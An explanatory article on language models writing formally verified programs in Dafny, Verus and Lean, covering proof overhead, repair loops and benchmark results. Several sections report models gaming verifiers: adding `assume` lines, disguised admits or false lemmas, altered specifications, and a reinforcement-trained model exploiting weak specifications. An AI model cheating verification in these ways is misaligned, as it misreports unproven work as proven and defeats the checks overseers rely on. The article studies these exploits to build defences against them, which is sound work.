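# Verified code generation by language models and the cost of requiring proofs

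## What a verified program is and what counts as proof overhead

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of its behaviour, with software checking the proof. Engineers have used it for operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries, where one mistake can be very expensive. It has stayed rare elsewhere, mostly because it takes so much labour. Microsoft's *Practical, High-Performance Verification in Rust* says that verifying system software has traditionally taken "heroic developer effort".

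Language models change that calculation because they can now write a program and its proof together. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, considered hand-made correctness proofs too tedious and expensive to be economical, and welcomed the prospect of an AI that supplies the result and the proof at once. Such an AI would make it possible to consider a *proof gate*, a rule that an AI's output may be used only if a checked proof accompanies it. Whether a proof gate is practical depends on how much extra work it requires and how much good work it rejects, both of which researchers can measure for programs.

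### Specification, implementation and proof

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a verified program into three parts. The *specification* is a formal statement of what the program must do, not how it does it. The *implementation* is the code that runs. The *proof* is extra material that never runs, which the *verifier*, a trusted piece of software, uses to check that the program meets its specification.

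A simplified version of one of their examples, in the programming language Dafny, contains all three. The method takes a sorted list of integers and a target, and returns the position of the first element that is at least as large as the target, or the length of the list if there is no such element.

```
method LowerBound(s: seq<int>, target: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
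  ensures 0 <= r <= |s|
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < r ==> s[i] < target
  ensures forall i :: r <= i < |s| ==> s[i] >= target
{
  r := 0;
  while r < |s| && s[r] < target
    invariant 0 <= r <= |s|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < r ==> s[i] < target
  {
    r := r + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines, with the method's signature, form the specification. A `requires` line is a precondition, which the caller must guarantee (here, that the list `s` is sorted). An `ensures` line is a postcondition, which the method guarantees when it returns (here, that every element before position `r` is less than the target and every element from `r` onward is at least the target). The two `invariant` lines are the proof. A *loop invariant* is a statement that holds before and after every pass through a loop. The remaining lines are ordinary code.

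Dafny derives *proof obligations* from this text, which are logical statements that the verifier must prove before it accepts the program. According to Dafny's documentation, these include every invariant, which must hold before the loop starts and at the end of each pass, and every postcondition, which must hold at the point of return. They also include the safety of operations such as reading a list at a given position. In this method, `r` starts at 0, so no elements come before it and the second invariant holds trivially. The loop body runs only when `s[r]` is below the target, so moving `r` one step to the right keeps the invariant true. The loop stops either at the end of the list or at an element that is at least the target. In the second case, every element further right is also at least the target because the list is sorted.

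Without the second invariant, Dafny rejects the method, even though the executable code is unchanged and still correct. The verifier relies only on a loop's invariants to determine what the loop does.

A test of the same method would run it on a chosen input, such as the list 1, 3, 5 with target 4, and check that the answer is 2. A test suite contains finitely many such cases, and one without an empty list will miss a fault that appears only on an empty list. The proof covers sorted lists of every length and every target, but it guarantees only what the specification states. The `ensures` lines don't limit running time, and the method goes through the list one element at a time, where a binary search would be much faster.

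### Automatic solvers and proof assistants

Dafny is an *auto-active verifier*, as is Verus, which checks programs written in Rust. Both translate the obligations into formulas and pass them to Z3, a satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver, an automatic prover for formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. The solver looks for values that would make an obligation false. If it proves that none exist, the obligation holds. According to Verus's guide, the solver can often prove simple properties by itself; for harder ones, the author adds annotations such as loop invariants, intermediate assertions and lemmas.

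Lean and Rocq are *proof assistants*, in which the author writes out the proof, usually as a script of tactics, commands that each transform what remains to be proved. Running the script builds a complete proof object, which a small program called the kernel checks step by step. The two versions of the list search that Zhao and colleagues print show the difference in labour. In Dafny, one assertion is enough to establish that everything to the right of the stopping point has also reached the target. In Lean, the author handles the stopping point and the positions beyond it as separate cases, then joins two inequalities by naming the lemma that permits it.

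Rocq is the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Its developers completed the renaming with Rocq 9.0 in March 2025, so most older literature uses the earlier name. Proof assistants can produce working software as well as mathematical proofs. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang (2026) had an AI agent write specifications, programs and proofs in Rocq for the parts of a project without side effects, then extract ordinary code from them.

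Automating proofs increases the amount of software that must be trusted. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean anything. Dafny's includes Z3, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a massive system with a known history of bugs. Lean requires more work from the author but relies on a much smaller kernel.

### An untrusted author and an ambiguous rejection

The verifier checks the proof itself, so its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a security mechanism based on this fact. It lets a host, such as an operating-system kernel, safely run machine code from an untrusted source. The host publishes a safety policy, and the source sends its code with a proof that the code obeys the policy. The host then computes the statement that needs proving from the code it received, and runs a simple validator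 on the proof. It has to trust only that validator and its own policy. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, validation usually fails, and if it succeeds, the altered code still obeys the policy.

The same argument applies if a language model writes the code instead of a stranger. Lecture notes from MIT classify model-written code as "untrusted search", along with Lean's own automation. Either may go wrong, so the kernel checks the output. Cook observes that an AI could well write an incorrect proof, but the proof assistant would reject it.

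This protection holds only if the author cannot change the specification and the gate rejects commands that skip the proof, such as `assume` in Dafny or `sorry` in Lean. Lean's developers class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For such proofs, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool that compares the submitted theorem with a trusted statement of it and can recheck the proof with several independently written kernels. Verifiers also have bugs. For example, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a kernel flaw that a user found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

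A verifier's rejection of a program is much less informative than its acceptance. *Integrated Environment for Diagnosing Verification Errors* (Christakis, Leino and colleagues) sorts failed verification attempts into genuine errors, spurious warnings and timeouts, and one of its small Dafny programs produces both a genuine error and a spurious warning. The program squares an integer, calls a method `Max` on the integer and its square, and asserts that the result is the square. `Max` mistakenly returns the smaller argument, so the verifier correctly reports an error. For the integer 2, the program gets 2 instead of 4. After a programmer fixes `Max`, the verifier still reports the same error, because Dafny checks a call using only the callee's specification, and the postcondition of `Max` guarantees only that the result is one of the two arguments. The program is now correct, but the verifier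 will reject it until someone strengthens the postcondition.

Another of their examples computes factorials and asserts that the last one is not zero. This is true, but proving it takes induction, which Dafny does not try there unless told to, and the solver generates instances of a known fact until it runs out of time. Better engineering can make such cases rarer but cannot eliminate them, because no algorithm can decide every statement in Dafny's logic. Dafny's documentation warns that a program that verifies today may also fail for reasons unrelated to correctness, after a small edit, on a new version of Dafny or on another platform. Verus' *SMT solving and automation* likewise warns that true assertions can fail, since Verus can prove only what Z3 can. A stuck proof in a proof assistant is also no evidence that the theorem is false, but the author can at least see where the attempt got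 stuck. Fang credits this feedback from Rocq with helping the agent repair its proofs.

Requiring a proof therefore errs mostly by rejecting correct programs, though how many is unknown. If the verifier is sound and the specification is fixed, no program that violates the specification gets through.

### Four quantities

A proof gate is a rule that people use an AI's output only when a proof comes with it. *Proof overhead* is everything a proof gate adds to the resources a task needs, or takes away from its result, compared with doing the task without proofs. Anyone who wanted AI agents to act only on proofs would also need to know how large this overhead is. Proof overhead has four parts, and each needs a different comparison.

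*Success loss* is the share of tasks that a model can solve when no proof is required but fails when one is. Measuring it requires running the same model on the same tasks with the same budget, with and without the proof requirement, and checking both sets of programs in a way that does not depend on the proof, such as with a hidden test suite. The results have to be compared task by task, because a model that solves 80 tasks out of 100 either way may have lost nothing, or may have lost 20 tasks and gained 20 others. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 500 real software issues under several conditions, including one with no verification and one in which the model had a verifier and instructions to write and prove its own specification. The same hidden tests scored the patches from both.

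The *effort ratio* is the tokens, money, time or lines needed with a proof, divided by those needed without one. It depends on how failed attempts are counted. Suppose 100 attempts cost $1 each without proofs and yield 80 usable programs, while 100 attempts with proofs cost $4 each and yield 40. The ratio is 4 per attempt but 8 per usable program, because the second figure includes the money spent on failed attempts. More effort can also reduce success loss, so neither measure means much alone. When Zhao and colleagues let Gemini 3 Flash revise its Dafny programs for up to 15 rounds, its success rate nearly tripled, but each round used more tokens.

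Requiring proofs may also yield *slower programs*. A specification for sorting accepts a slow method such as bubble sort as readily as a fast one such as merge sort, and requiring a proof favours whichever is easier to prove. Zhao and colleagues observed this with union-find, a data structure that tracks which items belong together. Some models left out path compression, the step that makes it fast. The verifier accepted Gemini 3 Flash's Dafny solutions to 56 percent of the problems, and 40 percent remained after a second model removed cheats and solutions that did not follow the requested algorithm. That gap is a warning sign but does not measure speed, which would require running the proved and unproved programs on the same inputs and comparing time and memory. Proofs could even make programs faster. Necula's host can skip run-time safety checks on code that carries a proof, and his network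 packet filters ran faster than similar filters built by other techniques.

The last part is the *effort of writing and auditing the specification*. People have to state formally what the program should do and check that the statement matches the intention, because a faulty specification can let faulty programs pass verification. Projects without proofs also put effort into requirements and tests, so only the additional effort counts as overhead. A log of the hours and tokens used to write and review specifications would measure it directly. Another useful comparison is to test the same model with a correct specification supplied and with the model writing its own, as Ma and colleagues did. The difference shows how much the model's success depends on being given the specification.

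Most published results are benchmark success rates, the share of tasks for which a verifier accepted the model's submission. A success rate by itself measures none of these four quantities. Zhao and colleagues point out that their scoring counts correct code as a failure if its proof is missing. If the success rate is 40 percent, the other 60 percent therefore combines tasks the model could not program with tasks it programmed correctly but could not prove, and only the second group counts as success loss. The rate also doesn't show what resources the same work would have required without proofs or how fast the accepted programs run. It also excludes the work of preparing specifications, which experts wrote and reviewed by hand in this benchmark before any model started.

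Acceptance can also mean very different things across systems. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method that has a model write Dafny as an intermediate step towards Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the samples. Of those, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked properties such as termination but little about whether the answers were right. They also had the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, write code directly with no specification or proof, the kind of baseline needed to measure success loss. But the systems also differed in their prompts and in how many generations and repairs they allowed, so a difference in results could come from any of these as well as from the proofs.

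## How a language model writes a program and its proof

A language model's first attempt at a program and its proof often fails verification, even if the code is correct. The model then uses the verifier's errors to revise its work. Searching a list is a small enough task that a reader can follow every revision.

### A linear search in Dafny

The method below, adapted from Dafny's introductory guide, searches an unsorted list for a number. It returns a position where the number occurs, or a negative number if the list doesn't contain it. Suppose a model receives the first three lines and writes the rest.

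```
method Find(s: seq<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0 ==> r < |s| && s[r] == key
  ensures r < 0 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] != key
{
  r := 0;
  while r < |s|
  {
    if s[r] == key { return; }
    r := r + 1;
  }
  r := -1;
}
```

The `ensures` lines state that a non-negative result is a position of the key, and that a negative result means the key is not in the list. The method has no precondition because it works on any list.

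The code is correct, but Dafny reports that a postcondition might not hold. The early `return` is fine, because the program has just compared `s[r]` with the key. The problem is the last line, where Dafny has to prove that no element equals the key. All it can use there is that the loop has ended, so `r` is no longer below the length of the list. It has no information about the elements the loop examined, so the model adds an invariant that supplies it:

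```
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < r ==> s[k] != key
```

Dafny now reports an index out of range inside the invariant itself. Nothing in the proof limits `r`, so `r` could exceed the length of the list, and `s[k]` could refer to a position that doesn't exist. The model therefore needs a bound on `r`. A natural guess is `0 <= r < |s|`, which resembles the loop condition, but Dafny rejects that too, because the last pass through the loop moves `r` to `|s|`. Replacing `<` with `<=` solves the problem:

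```
  while r < |s|
    invariant 0 <= r <= |s|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < r ==> s[k] != key
```

When the loop ends, its condition is false, so `r` is at least `|s|`. By one invariant, `r` is also at most `|s|`, so it equals the length of the list, and the other invariant covers every element.

The model never changed the executable code, but the first error was not enough to show that this code was correct. If the search had mistakenly started at position 1, Dafny would have reported the same failed postcondition. Dafny would locate that mistake only with the invariants in place, by reporting that they do not hold when the loop starts. Dafny can also produce a possible counterexample, but its reference manual recommends treating it as a hint because it may not violate the assertion.

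Larger programs often need more than invariants. In the dataset behind *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), 56 percent of the Dafny programs also required assertions or lemmas. Programmers can't easily predict which ones a program needs, because that depends on the solver's heuristics. They usually add them in response to errors, and the paper's prompts have the model do the same.

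### The same search in Lean

A Lean author would typically write the search as a recursive function and prove theorems about it separately. This version returns `none` if the key is missing:

```
def find (key : Int) : List Int → Option Nat
  | [] => none
  | y :: ys => if y = key then some 0 else (find key ys).map (· + 1)

theorem find_none (key : Int) (s : List Int) :
    find key s = none → ∀ x ∈ s, x ≠ key := by
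  induction s with
  | nil => intro _ x hx; cases hx
  | cons y ys ih =>
    intro h x hx
    by_cases hy : y = key
    · simp [find, hy] at h
    · have h' : find key ys = none := by simpa [find, hy] using h
      cases hx with
      | head => exact hy
      | tail _ hx' => exact ih h' x hx'
```

The theorem is that if the search returns `none`, no element equals the key. The proof is by induction on the list. An empty list has no elements, so there is nothing to show. Otherwise the list has a first element `y` and a remainder `ys`, and the induction hypothesis `ih` is that the theorem holds for `ys`. If `y` were the key, the search would have returned a position, which contradicts `h`. So `y` is not the key, and the search of `ys` must also have returned `none`. Any element `x` is either `y` or a member of `ys`, and by `ih` no member of `ys` equals the key.

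In Dafny, Z3 handled such cases by itself once it had the invariants. The Lean version also needs a second theorem showing that a returned position contains the key. Verus requires different extra work. Zhao and colleagues' Verus code for their own list search converts machine integers into mathematical ones and repeats inside the loop that the list is sorted.

On the other hand, Lean gives more useful feedback. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) notes that Lean shows the remaining goal and the available facts at each step, while an SMT solver usually returns a generic counterexample or a timeout. If the model left the last case of `find_none` unfinished, Lean would show `x ≠ key` as the remaining goal and list `ih` and `hx'` among the available facts.

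Lean's better feedback did not make it the easier language for Gemini 3 Flash, a model from December 2025. Zhao and colleagues categorized the model's errors over 15 rounds of repair. In Dafny, it fixed most syntax and type errors within a few rounds and then worked on the logic. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted throughout. In Lean, it kept citing nonexistent lemmas and often misapplied real ones.

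### The repair loop

Most systems automate this process with a *repair loop*:

1. Give the model the task, the fixed specification and any notes from earlier attempts.
2. Have the model write the code and the proof, or whichever part is missing.
3. Check that the model has not changed the specification or used a command that skips the proof.
4. Run the verifier with a time limit.
5. If the verifier accepts the program, stop. Otherwise, return the errors to the model and repeat, until the budget runs out.

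After a failure, designers can show the model its failed attempt and the errors, or ask it to start afresh. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) compared these options on difficult mathematics problems in Lean. With four fresh attempts per problem, Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small general-purpose model, solved 45 of 167. It solved 40 when given an earlier failed proof with Lean's error message, and only 18 when given the failed proof alone. Adding the error message therefore undid most of the harm of showing the failed proof, but repair still did not beat starting afresh. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model specialised in proofs, solved 34 of 137 problems with fresh attempts and 12 when given a failed proof and its error message.

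Copying is a likely reason. Given only its own failed proof, DeepSeek-Prover reproduced that proof in 61 percent of its attempts. A failed proof of another theorem did little harm.

Larger models may use feedback better. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash kept improving over many rounds, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped gaining after the first few. But more attempts help any model, even without feedback. When they gave GPT-OSS-120B the same total number of generations as either repairs or independent attempts, repair had no clear advantage. They did not report this comparison for Gemini, so part of its improvement may come from trying more often.

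Another choice is how much the model may rewrite. *SkillForge* (2026) divides each repair of a Dafny program into separate steps for classifying the error, proposing and testing loop invariants, and making the smallest edit that could fix the problem. It keeps edits small because regenerating the whole program often introduces new errors. However, *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* reports that repeated repairs made the results much longer than hand-written proofs, because each round left behind more assertions and lemmas. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) addresses this with a tool that removes unnecessary invariants. A second tool blocks any change to the program's logic, so that the model can't make a proof easier by altering the code.

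A system may also settle the code before attempting a proof, or let the model revise both together. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) left this choice to coding agents, which had 90 minutes to fill in multi-file Lean projects. The agents could change their code at any time, but they generally settled it in the first half of the run. When they got stuck on a proof, they kept working on it instead of returning to the code.

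Finally, the loop needs a limit on the number of attempts. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) allowed five on most tasks, and ten on a harder set about arithmetic with very large numbers. Breen and colleagues allowed 20 for their system AxDafny, which appears below. A failed attempt does not show whether the next one would succeed, so any limit stops the loop on some programs that the model could have proved.

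### Where the tokens go

A repair loop uses tokens mainly on failed drafts, the proof text and rereading earlier attempts, and rereading can use the most. A longer experiment by Li and Li allowed up to 64 attempts at each of 11 problems per model. Qwen's repair attempts took about 9,100 input tokens on average, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt, because the repair prompt included earlier failures and their errors. With 200,000 tokens for each run, repair solved 26 percentage points fewer problems than fresh attempts for Qwen and 74 points fewer for DeepSeek-Prover, although the Qwen figure is uncertain because there were so few problems. When only the tokens that Qwen generated are counted, the two methods performed equally well with a budget of 20,000.

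In larger projects, the proof is also much longer than the code. `Find` has five lines of executable statements and two of invariants, but in Ye and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting wrote a median of 65 lines of code in the first 30 minutes and then added no more. Its proofs grew from 883 lines at that point to 1,077 by the end, or about 17 lines per line of code.

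Much of the proof text consists of lemmas that several proofs share. In the projects that agents completed, a median of over 70 percent of proof lines were in these lemmas. Completed projects also contained about twice as much proof text as unfinished ones, but similar amounts of code.

### Checks against empty proofs

Programmers use commands that skip the proof, such as `assume`, to postpone part of a proof or to describe outside code. A model can use these escape hatches to pass without proving anything. In the first version of `Find`, one line before `r := -1` would remove the error:

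```
  assume forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] != key;
```

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives a real example in Verus. The program had to determine whether every number in a list was below a threshold. The model wrote a correct loop with no invariants, then added an `assume` statement that all the numbers were below the threshold.

The simplest defence is to ban such commands, along with new axioms, but searching for the banned words does not catch every use. *TLA-Verus* (2026) lists ways to disguise them, such as importing Verus' `admit` command under another name or hiding `assume(false)` inside a macro. Another is to add a lemma that concludes `false`, marked so that Verus does not check its body. Since anything follows from a false statement, the model can use that lemma to prove anything, and Verus still reports zero errors. The checker in *TLA-Verus*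 therefore compares the submission with the original task and rejects any new command of this kind.

Some Dafny loopholes involve no special word. According to Dafny's reference manual, a loop without a body is treated as an assumption that its invariants hold, and other code can rely on the postconditions of a method without a body. Dafny's `audit` command reports these missing bodies.

The model must also be unable to change the specification. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes an automatic comparison of the specifications before and after the model's edits. Ye and colleagues use a grader that copies only the text between certain markers into a fresh version of the project, so edits anywhere else have no effect. The grader also accepts only axioms on an approved list, and a second model looks for subtler ways of cheating. These precautions matter even for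 strong models. For 14 percent of the specifications that GPT-5.5 had failed to prove by the end of its runs, the grader had rejected the model's work as cheating.

Checking that every original line is still present can miss an added line. A new `requires` line on the main method narrows the inputs for which the guarantee holds, and `requires false` would exclude all of them. *Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) found a mild case among 292 generated programs, in which the model had added preconditions that the task description implied but the fixed specification lacked. A proof gate should therefore require the main method's specification to be identical to the original, while allowing new specifications for helper methods.

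### AxDafny

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) combines these components in a system that writes both code and proofs in Dafny. Each round has three parts. A *proposer* writes a complete Dafny file. A *reviewer* checks that the original `requires` and `ensures` lines are still there, searches for banned commands and runs Dafny. If Dafny accepts the file, the reviewer uses a language model to look for other tricks, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true. A *memory* keeps the last attempt in full and replaces earlier ones with a summary of their lessons, which the model rewrites after every round.

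To test it, Breen and colleagues built LCB-Pro-Dafny from 250 competitive programming problems: 100 easy, 100 medium and 50 hard. Each problem comes with an English description, a method signature and a specification. Models helped draft the specifications, and people reviewed them. A model also compared them with the original problems and flagged 14 for correction. One draft, for example, allowed a set of chosen objects to include the same object twice. Breen and colleagues also tried programs that always returned a constant or empty result, and Dafny accepted none of them on the 234 problems where this test applied.

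AxDafny solved 56.4 percent of the problems, while a single attempt by GPT-5.5 with the same description and specification solved 11.6 percent. On the hard problems, AxDafny solved 28 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 4 percent. AxDafny had up to 20 attempts, so this gain combines the effects of feedback, memory and extra tries. Twenty independent attempts by GPT-5.5 would have been a fairer baseline. AxDafny's results also depended on the model, with 52 easy problems solved using Claude Opus 4.5, 77 using Gemini 3.1 Pro and 86 using GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort.

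Breen and colleagues also ran AxDafny on DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing Dafny programs. The code and specifications are complete, and the model only has to restore the missing invariants and assertions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AxDafny verified 725 programs, or 92.7 percent, compared with 68.5 percent for a single attempt by the same model. Most of the gain came in the first five rounds, whereas on LCB-Pro-Dafny the success rate kept rising with further rounds.

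The best earlier result on DafnyBench was 86.2 percent, from Banerjee and colleagues' DafnyPro. AxDafny scored 6.5 points higher, but this does not show that its method is better, because DafnyPro used a much older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. However, DafnyPro had the advantage of a hand-made library of proof hints, without which it scored 76.2 percent.

Breen and colleagues then translated the verified solutions to the easy and medium competition problems into Python and ran them with the original tests and time limits.

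| Difficulty | Verified | Passed the tests | Too slow | Too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

Of 127 verified programs, only 38 passed the run-time tests, but none failed by giving a wrong answer. The specifications generally did not limit running time, so the models could choose slow algorithms that were easier to verify. Some failures may instead be due to Dafny's translation to Python, which can produce slow code for structures such as sets and maps. Breen and colleagues only partly corrected for this. Their result therefore shows that a verified program can still fail run-time tests, but not how much the proof requirement slowed the programs.

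### Choosing a program that is easier to prove

If the specification does not dictate the algorithm, a system can search for both a better proof and a program that is easier to prove. Yu and Martins tested this with Why3, a verification platform that sends proof obligations to several automatic solvers. They selected 73 programming tasks about integers, arrays and lists, and had models write four programs for each. Two stored the data in an array and two in a linked list, with one program in each pair using a loop and the other using recursion.

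In their system, GPT-5.5 first writes one specification for the array programs and another for the list programs. The system freezes each specification only after Why3 proves that it agrees with seven examples from the task. GPT-5.4 then writes the four programs, with up to five attempts to make each one pass 20 tests. Finally, GPT-5.5 adds invariants, lemmas and other proof material, which it may repair up to twice. GPT-5.5 may also make small changes to the code that preserve its behaviour, but it may not change the specification, switch between arrays and lists, or replace a loop with recursion.

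All 292 programs passed their tests before the proof stage. The table shows how many of them Why3 could verify. Each row covers 73 programs, except the last, which covers all 292.

| Program | Verified at first | Verified after two repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Array, recursion | 28 | 44 |
| Array, loop | 21 | 35 |
| List, recursion | 30 | 40 |
| List, loop | 17 | 35 |
| All programs | 96 | 154 |

The choice between arrays and lists made little difference overall, but recursion was easier to verify than loops. Yu and Martins explain that many of the specifications are themselves recursive, so a proof can follow the program's calls one at a time. For a loop, the model has to find an invariant that summarises everything the loop has processed so far.

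At least one of the four programs passed for 49 of the 73 tasks, compared with 44 for recursive array programs alone. For 25 tasks, some programs passed and others failed. Some of the five extra successes may come from having four attempts and not from the variety of programs, since Yu and Martins did not test four attempts at the same kind of program. The success rates also apply only to tasks that suit automatic solvers. Yu and Martins started with about 2,900 tasks and kept only those for which their system could produce acceptable specifications for both arrays and lists.

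Many of the 138 unverified programs were close to passing. Why3 left only one main proof goal unproved in 62 of them, and at most three in 110. One program looked for the longest stretch of a list in which the numbers alternately rise and fall. The proof needed the missing fact that such a stretch still alternates after its last element is removed. Yu and Martins added lemmas for this by hand, and Why3 accepted the program with its code and specification unchanged.

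Ye and colleagues observed agents making the same trade unprompted. In five runs, an agent wrote a simpler algorithm to replace one that was hard to verify, and the new algorithm met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those runs, but only 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. The simpler programs behaved correctly but were less efficient. Writing their own code did not always help the agents. Over all the matched runs, they completed 13 projects only when they wrote the code themselves, and 17 only when they were given it.

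## How often language models succeed

In early 2026, Gemini 3 Flash wrote programs and proofs that Lean accepted for 7 of 77 classical algorithms. In November 2026, an open-weight model did so for all 77. The later model was better, but it also had far more time and many more chances to revise. Differences like these make most published success rates hard to compare. A rate depends on the verification language, which parts of the program the model receives, the number of attempts, and whether the results combine several models. It can also rise because the answers were in a model's training data.

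### One model or nine

*A benchmark for vericoding*, released in September 2025, has the largest set of tasks, with 12,504 formal specifications (3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean). The specifications come from older verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries, and language models translated many of them from one language into another. The model being tested receives a specification and writes both the code and the proof.

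The best-known results are 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. A task counted as solved if at least one of nine models solved it. The best single model did considerably worse in every language.

| Language | Tasks tested | Best single model | All nine pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | about 2,330 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
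| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The tests used only tasks that had passed compilation and quality checks. The Lean row also leaves out 4,006 programming exercises with weaker specifications, of which GPT-5 solved 38 percent.

Pooling is a reasonable way to use a verifier, because someone who runs all nine models can keep whichever program passes without knowing in advance which model will get it right. But they also have to pay for running all nine. For most tasks, the pooled rate allows up to 45 attempts, five from each model.

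The three rows aren't a fair comparison of the languages, because the tasks differ. About a quarter of the Lean tasks came from the documentation of NumPy, a numerical library, and used a new Lean feature for stating specifications. The nine models together solved 7.6 percent of these, compared with 77.9 percent of the Dafny tasks from the same source. Without the NumPy tasks, the pooled Lean rate would be about 33 percent.

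People who inspected a sample of accepted solutions also judged about 9 percent of the specifications too weak and another 15 percent badly translated. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model on Dafny versions of programming exercises, rewarding it when the verifier accepted its work. Its score rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but it had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model read the verifier's errors during training, the score rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

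### Finished programs and new ones

The highest success rates in Dafny come from DafnyBench, an easier test in which the model only restores missing hints to 782 finished programs. Claude 3 Opus had the best result in June 2024, at 68 percent. In 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* reported 89.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and about 96 percent for all models pooled, although several attempted only part of the set. Breen and colleagues later reached 92.7 percent with a single model using AxDafny.

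None of these rates measures how well a model writes verified programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* allows a rough comparison because it also includes 443 tasks made by deleting both the code and the proof from DafnyBench programs. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.0 percent of them, 22 percentage points less than when it was given the code. The prompts and the selection of programs also differed, so not all of that gap comes from having to write the code.

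Solutions to DafnyBench are also especially likely to appear in training data, because many of its programs came from GitHub, where the complete versions, including the hints, were public. A model may therefore reproduce a missing invariant from its training data instead of deriving it.

### The same algorithms in three languages

AlgoVeri, a February 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, compares Dafny, Verus and Lean on the same 77 classical algorithms. To make the comparison fair, experts wrote specifications with the same meaning in all three languages. The benchmark covers topics such as sorting, heaps, balanced trees, shortest paths and maximum flow. Many of the algorithms are hard to verify because their correctness depends on a whole data structure. In a red-black tree, for example, it is fairly easy to prove that one local rearrangement keeps the elements in order, but much harder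 to prove that an insertion keeps the entire tree balanced.

The table shows the share of algorithms for which the verifier accepted a program, before and after filtering out cheats and wrong algorithms. Gemini 3 Flash had 15 rounds of repair and GPT-5.3 Codex had eight.

| Language | Gemini 3 Flash, accepted | Gemini 3 Flash, after filter | GPT-5.3 Codex, accepted | GPT-5.3 Codex, after filter |
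|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 55.8% | 40.3% | 49.4% | 42.9% |
| Verus | 26.0% | 24.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Lean | 9.1% | 7.8% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

With so few algorithms, small differences in success rate could be due to chance. GPT-5.3 Codex leads in Dafny by only two algorithms, and the 95 percent confidence interval around Gemini's 40.3 percent runs from about 30 to 51 percent. Dafny's advantage over the other two languages is too large to dismiss as chance.

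Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to what each one requires of the person or model writing the code. Dafny has integers of unlimited size and manages memory automatically, so the proof can deal mainly with the algorithm. Verus checks real Rust code, where integers have a fixed size, so the proof must also show that arithmetic never overflows. The code must also obey Rust's rules about which part of a program owns each piece of data. Verus annotations sit inside Rust macros, so they must satisfy two sets of syntax rules at once, and models have seen few examples of them. This is consistent with the syntax and type errors that Gemini kept making in Verus. In Lean, the model has to find the right lemma in a very large library and apply it correctly.

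The benchmark's design may explain part of Lean's low score. To keep the three versions aligned, Zhao and colleagues avoided recursive definitions in their specifications, although such definitions often suit Lean proofs.

They also argue that the earlier rates of over 80 percent in Dafny and 40 percent in Verus made the field look more advanced than it was, because many of the tasks were elementary. Those rates, however, were pooled across models. For single models, the rate fell from 67.5 to about 40 percent in Dafny, but only from 30.9 to 24.7 percent in Verus. These figures still support their argument for Dafny, but only weakly for Verus.

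### Code, specification and proof scored separately

A single success rate doesn't show which part of the work the model failed at, so *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scores the parts separately on 189 Lean tasks. Each task has a description, reference code, a reference specification and tests. The programs are short, with a median of nine lines.

Tests check whether the code is correct, and Lean checks the proof. Judging a specification is harder. Ye and colleagues require it to accept every correct program and reject every incorrect one. For example, one task removes the element at position `k` from an array, so `k` must be less than the array's size. A precondition that stops one position earlier wrongly excludes the last element, and one that stops a position later allows a position that doesn't exist. Their evaluator first tries to prove that the model's specification agrees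 with the reference specification, but it usually has to use tests instead.

VeriContest, published in May 2026, scores the same parts for about a thousand competitive programming problems in Rust, with proofs in Verus. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the benchmark's results. The table gives the best general-purpose model's single-attempt score on each benchmark.

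| Part of the work | VERINA, o3 | VeriContest, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.6% | 92.2% |
| Specification | 52.3% | 48.3% |
| Proof, with correct code and specification supplied | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| All three | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Both models were far better at programming than at proving. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for more than nine problems in ten, but could prove only one in seven correct when given the code and specification. The models had one attempt at each proof and could not run the verifier.

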